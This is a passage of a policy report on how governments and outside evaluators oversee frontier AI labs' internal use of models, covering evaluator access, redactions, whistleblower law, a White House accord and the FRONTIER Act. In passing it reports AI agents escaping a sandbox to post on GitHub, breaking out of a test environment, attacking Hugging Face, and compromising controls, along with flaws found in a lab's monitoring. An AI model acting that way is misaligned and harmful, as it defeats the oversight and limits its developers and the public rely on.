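| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort on site | OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve publication |
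| Anthropic's second tier | More information than the first tier | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier, including METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

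The evaluators' earlier work at OpenAI shows why the terms matter. METR and Redwood, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's safeguards for three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. A regulator that receives a similar assurance in an internal-use risk report should ask who has checked it.

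Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it could delay or suppress an accurate warning.

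In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it needs for a particular study, rather than the general access an employee has. METR's first study, for instance, covers only one training run, though METR can set its own priorities within that run. An embedded evaluator with such a limited assignment could miss a dangerous use of a different model elsewhere in the company.

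Mowshowitz also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may make training safer, but it does less to help outsiders check what OpenAI reports.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR therefore has no fee to lose, but it would struggle to do this work if the companies withdrew that access.

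The companies also choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

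METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that this pressure can affect a report even when the evaluators keep control of it. The two groups planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A less persistent team might have reported on the incomplete set.

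The investigators changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, the report left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is a good reason not to leave it to developers to invite evaluators.

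### When the evaluator can't show its evidence

METR's assessments of Anthropic in November are the clearest example so far of an outsider checking a public claim against private evidence. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR received was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above two plausible.

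The public version said that progress had accelerated by a factor of "less than two". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't exactly false, because the central estimate was below two, but people who read only that version couldn't have known how close to two the estimate was.

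In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

METR also published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. On benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

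Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed somewhat about what the evidence meant.

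Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that revealing them could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks.

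That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from rivals, but doing so leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR has less reason to play down the speedup. If a second team with the same access reached similar conclusions without consulting METR, readers would have less reason to worry that either team had misread the evidence.

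### Audits and whistleblowers

All of these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord in which companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If auditors there mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, a framework that barely mentions internal use will give them little to examine.

California's registry identifies AI auditors, but registration doesn't by itself give an auditor access to a company's logs or require a company to hire one.

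Employees may notice a false report sooner than any auditor. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to whoever made a disclosure, and share disclosures with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

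The main gap is that SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training code might discover that experts don't really review a model's changes, but would probably fall outside this group. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer if they reported a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, though it might not help if the practice was dangerous but legal.

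Contractors and evaluators who work for another organisation aren't covered employees under SB 53. An embedded evaluator who reported a danger without the company's consent might therefore have to rely on other laws, or on a contract that the company helped to write.

SB 53 also protects reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not those made to journalists or to Cal OES, the office that receives the internal-use summaries. A developer doesn't have to show those summaries to its staff, so an employee who knows what happened inside the company may not know that it told the state something different.

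## Should governments require more reporting, or less?

The US federal government required reports from AI developers before any state did. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The order built on voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made earlier that year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting the information every quarter, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

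The duty to report began with training, so it covered models that a company never released. But the order didn't require companies to report what staff did with a finished model or what the model could access inside the company, and it didn't let the government stop a training run. The order lasted less than 15 months, because a new president can revoke an executive order and did so on his first day in office.

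Since then, some people have argued that voluntary commitments are enough, and others that the state laws should stand. Others want a national reporting law, and some think the riskiest internal use should need approval first.

### Relying on voluntary commitments

The main voluntary commitment in the United States is the accord that Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models "during training and deployment", have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

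Supporters can point to this approach's speed. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

A voluntary scheme is also easier to change. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that developers have technical knowledge regulators may lack, and that detailed rules could quickly become obsolete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

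The accord clearly covers some internal use. Companies must ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the attack on Hugging Face would violate that requirement. But the reports go to the board committee, and the quoted text doesn't require a company to send them to the government or publish them. National Law Review adds that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and doesn't specify what auditors must test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company for deceiving the public, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk a lawsuit, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust".

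Federal agencies have also issued voluntary guidance that deals with internal use more directly. In October, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for training and evaluating AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should assess the risks before starting a training run, evaluation or deployment, and begin only when their leadership is satisfied.

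The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can count even if nobody is hurt, so the definition would probably cover OpenAI's agent that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, although California's SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report it. The agencies also define near-misses, and both definitions would be useful in a reporting law, but for now developers don't have to use them.

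The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* argues that there is no empirical basis for estimating the chance that AI will exterminate humanity. It recommends investing in security, testing, monitoring and accountability, and points out that more capable AI could give safety researchers better tools. This is a reasonable argument against slowing AI down based on a guess, but not against reporting. If there is too little evidence about how dangerous frontier models are, records of how they behave inside companies would add to it.

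Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust require collaboration with the government.

### Keeping the state laws

State legislators reply that they acted because Congress didn't. At a debate in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year federal freeze on state AI laws.

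Keeping the state laws would preserve California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk. States could also fix the summaries' main defects by specifying the minimum they must contain, requiring them at fixed intervals, and letting officials check them. California is already considering stronger rules, including independent testing during development, and Congress would probably take longer to agree on anything similar.

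But a state can regulate frontier AI without asking for much information about internal use. Fiefia's own bill would have made large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The article mentions no requirement to report regularly on internal use. The bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

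### A national reporting law

Supporters of a national law can argue that the risks of internal use don't stop at a state's borders. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes automated AI research as dangerous and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The think tank proposes a special committee of both houses that could write a reporting rule, rather than proposing a rule directly.

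The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Just after an AI system broke out of its developer's test environment, Representative Houchin, a Republican who supports the bill, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Trahan's office.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53 but differs from it in several ways that matter for internal use:

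- A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company decides "whether to internally utilize" a model. SB 53 asks about this decision only when the company will use the model "extensively".
- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Under SB 53, developers decide for themselves what is adequate.
- An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework.
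- Loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if it harmed nobody, as would any theft of weights.

Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. If the attack on Hugging Face counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 24 July at the latest.

An independent verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, would also assess whether the largest developers' safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a substantive standard, which SB 53 lacks, but it could be too lenient for internal use. A company that expects a model to double the speed of its research could claim enormous benefits and use them to justify a large risk to people who had no say.

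The bill also shares two of SB 53's weaknesses. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, and a developer counts as large only if it has both spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the past three years. That revenue threshold is far below California's, but a rich laboratory that sells nothing would still not count as large.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would make developers disclose recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to develop further AI models largely without people) and have it audited. This would bring the bill closer to the scheme Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed in August. Trahan has published a summary but not the full text, so the public can't yet tell which figures developers would have to disclose.

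### Approval before internal use

A developer can report a danger to officials and keep running the model. People who want approval required before a model runs can argue that some of the harm may be irreversible by the time anyone reads the report. A company can't recall stolen weights, for example.

Most proposals for a government veto don't apply before internal use begins. Anthropic wants a new agency that could test frontier models and block a dangerous release. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Neither power would clearly stop a company from using the same model internally. A much broader bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

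The July version of the FRONTIER Act is more limited. Staff could start using a model without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its internal use if there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's summary. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

Requiring approval every time would be slow if the review was thorough. METR took two months to review one section of Anthropic's February report. A review that long would have more than doubled the 42 days between Claude Mythos Preview's first use and its announcement. Anthropic's own 24-hour review caused little delay but missed the model's worst behaviour. Approval would also have to apply to a specific version of a model, and some companies may change their internal models every day.

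Legislators could avoid some of these problems by requiring approval only for a few especially risky steps, such as letting a model change training code without human review. A company would know when it was about to take such a step, and a regulator wouldn't have to approve every new version of a model.

### What the developers propose

The developers' own proposals mostly concern release. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compare the main policy statements of five companies:

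| Company | What the government or an approved body would do | What this could mean for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test frontier models and block a dangerous release | The veto applies to release, but Anthropic also suggests a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Test models at a federal centre, while states require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | It depends on what the frameworks and audits must cover |
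| Google | Receive a developer's own certification before it releases a significantly more capable model | Little, unless the certification describes earlier use |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | License the release of powerful models and the data centres that train them | Officials would know about large training runs in advance |
| Meta | Receive partly trained models and technical staff from the companies | Officials could examine models before release |

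Meta's proposal is surprising, because the company rejects government review before release and doesn't mention external audits. Officials could learn more from access to a partly trained model than from a written report. The value of that access would depend on whether they had time to study the model and could question the company about how staff were using it.

Anthropic's suggested treaty would depend on information about internal use, because released models alone would not show either country whether the other was slowing recursive self-improvement. Inspectors would need something like the figures on computing power and autonomous research that ARI wants American developers to report.

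### How much would reporting cost?

The best-known estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its chief economist calculated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

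Even if those assumptions are right, the estimate is of little use for judging internal-use reports, because it covers state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 of those laws in 2025. A rule about hiring software could affect thousands of businesses, while only a handful of developers would have to report on the internal use of frontier models.

To estimate the cost roughly, suppose a developer needs ten full-time employees to prepare its reports, at $1 million a year each. A company that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large developer spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so the reports would add 3% to its spending. For a company at the threshold for the largest developers, about $3.3 billion a year, they would add 0.3%.

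The time that reporting takes from experts may matter more than the money it costs. The people best able to write a report on misaligned models are often the ones trying to prevent misalignment, so a rule requiring a long new document every month could make a company less safe.

Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told the December debate that inconsistent rules are particularly expensive for smaller businesses. That matters for AI laws in general, but the thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exempt small companies from most of the duties discussed here. Voluntary schemes can also disadvantage small companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories objected after the government met with the leading companies at the White House in August and kept the resulting rules for frontier models private.

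### Would a patchwork be worse than a federal override?

Companies and the Trump administration say that having different rules in each state is confusing. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do so. A company might be unable to comply with both requirements.

The laws on frontier AI conflict much less. New York and Illinois modelled their frameworks on California's SB 53, and Utah's failed bill used the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The differences could become harder to manage as more states pass laws, especially if each state requires its own figures in its own format.

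A better argument for a national law is that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in cybersecurity and weapons that no company can replicate, as OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes. State offices mostly lack these too, so a federal office could make better use of a report about a foreign government's attempt to steal weights. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls OpenAI's plan "reverse federalism" because it would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework.

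But a national law doesn't have to override stronger state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, warned in June that an earlier draft from Trahan and Obernolte would turn the floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft included a three-year limit on state laws. Fiefia objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

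The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Depending on how courts read "new", California might be able to keep its current summaries but not add the stronger requirements it is considering. Trahan's rewrite would let more protective state laws stand and override only weaker ones.

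This would preserve the best state rules, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a federal law might require a two-page report every three months, while a state law requires a 50-page report once a year. The state's report would contain more evidence, but it would usually arrive too late for a model that staff use for only six weeks. The company could file both, at some extra cost.

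In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration has since tried to weaken those laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funds. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

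The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Federal pressure can still affect state laws before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department was suing the state.

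Overriding the state laws without replacing them would be the worst option. The federal government would then have no regular information about internal use, and California would lose the little it has. Having several similar state laws is a nuisance for developers, but they can mostly comply by meeting the strictest one.

### Would reporting help China catch up?

Trump has resisted new regulation partly because he wants to keep the American lead over China. "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead", he told industry executives, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Meta has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose that lead.

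Meta's argument is about delay, but under SB 53 or ARI's proposal, a developer can keep using a model while its staff write the report. Reporting can still hurt the developer's competitiveness, mainly by taking up staff time and creating a risk that a rival or a foreign government obtains the report. Redaction and good security at the receiving office can reduce that risk.

The argument is stronger against mandatory approval, because delays add up when a company uses each model to build the next. If each generation takes six months, a developer produces seven in three and a half years. If it has to wait a month for approval each time, it produces only six. A Chinese competitor that didn't have to wait would gain a generation, unless China adopted similar rules.

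But a lead is worth less if someone can steal it. A report that revealed weak protection of unreleased weights could prevent a foreign government from stealing years of American research at once. People who worry most about Chinese competition therefore have good reason to want reports on security and insider threats, even if they oppose other rules.

### Is a report useful without the power to act on it?

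Information alone has sometimes made companies change what they do. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own records, and METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a risk report. In both cases, someone with relevant expertise learned of the problem and could act on it. California's internal-use summaries are less likely to have this effect, because few people can read them and SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a dangerous use.

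The FRONTIER Act would combine reports with a power to act only in extreme cases. The bill sets the same high bar for catastrophic risk as SB 53, and an emergency order also requires the risk to be present or impending. Officials might know for months that a developer's experts reviewed only 5% of the changes its models made to training code and still have no grounds for an emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events".

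The licensed verifiers could partly fill this gap. They would have to show the Commerce Department how they planned to prescribe corrective action and check that the company had taken it. A verifier could then tell a developer to review more changes long before a catastrophe was imminent. But these assessments would cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

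A power to stop internal use also depends on reporting, since officials can't suspend the use of a model they don't know exists. Reporting is therefore a sensible first step even for people who ultimately want governments to require approval, provided that the law doesn't stop at reporting.

### What governments are doing now

The Trump administration is considering mandatory reports of incidents. On 4 October, Trump created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027. The exact date depends on whether the period began with the announcement or the charter.

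MeriTalk reports that Clayton has said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". He cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department during tests. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force has already told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the industry to police itself, and Clayton's public statements have been about incidents rather than regular reports on internal use.

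The Justice Department has formed its own task force, which will advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation" and has taken over the team responsible for challenging state laws, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The administration could therefore ask developers for incident reports while trying to limit what states can require.

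The midterm elections have improved the prospects for a reporting law in Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Trahan may advance her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. But Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they would need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

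They also disagree about procedure. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders oppose a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. Reporting is only one of the options before Congress. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a Senate framework for catastrophic risks and a separate draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

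The United Kingdom has relied mainly on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, sometimes before release, but only by agreement with the developers. In July 2024 the government said it would seek a law covering companies that develop the most powerful models, but none has passed. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so much important internal use probably takes place in a country where developers have no specific duty to report the risks of that use.
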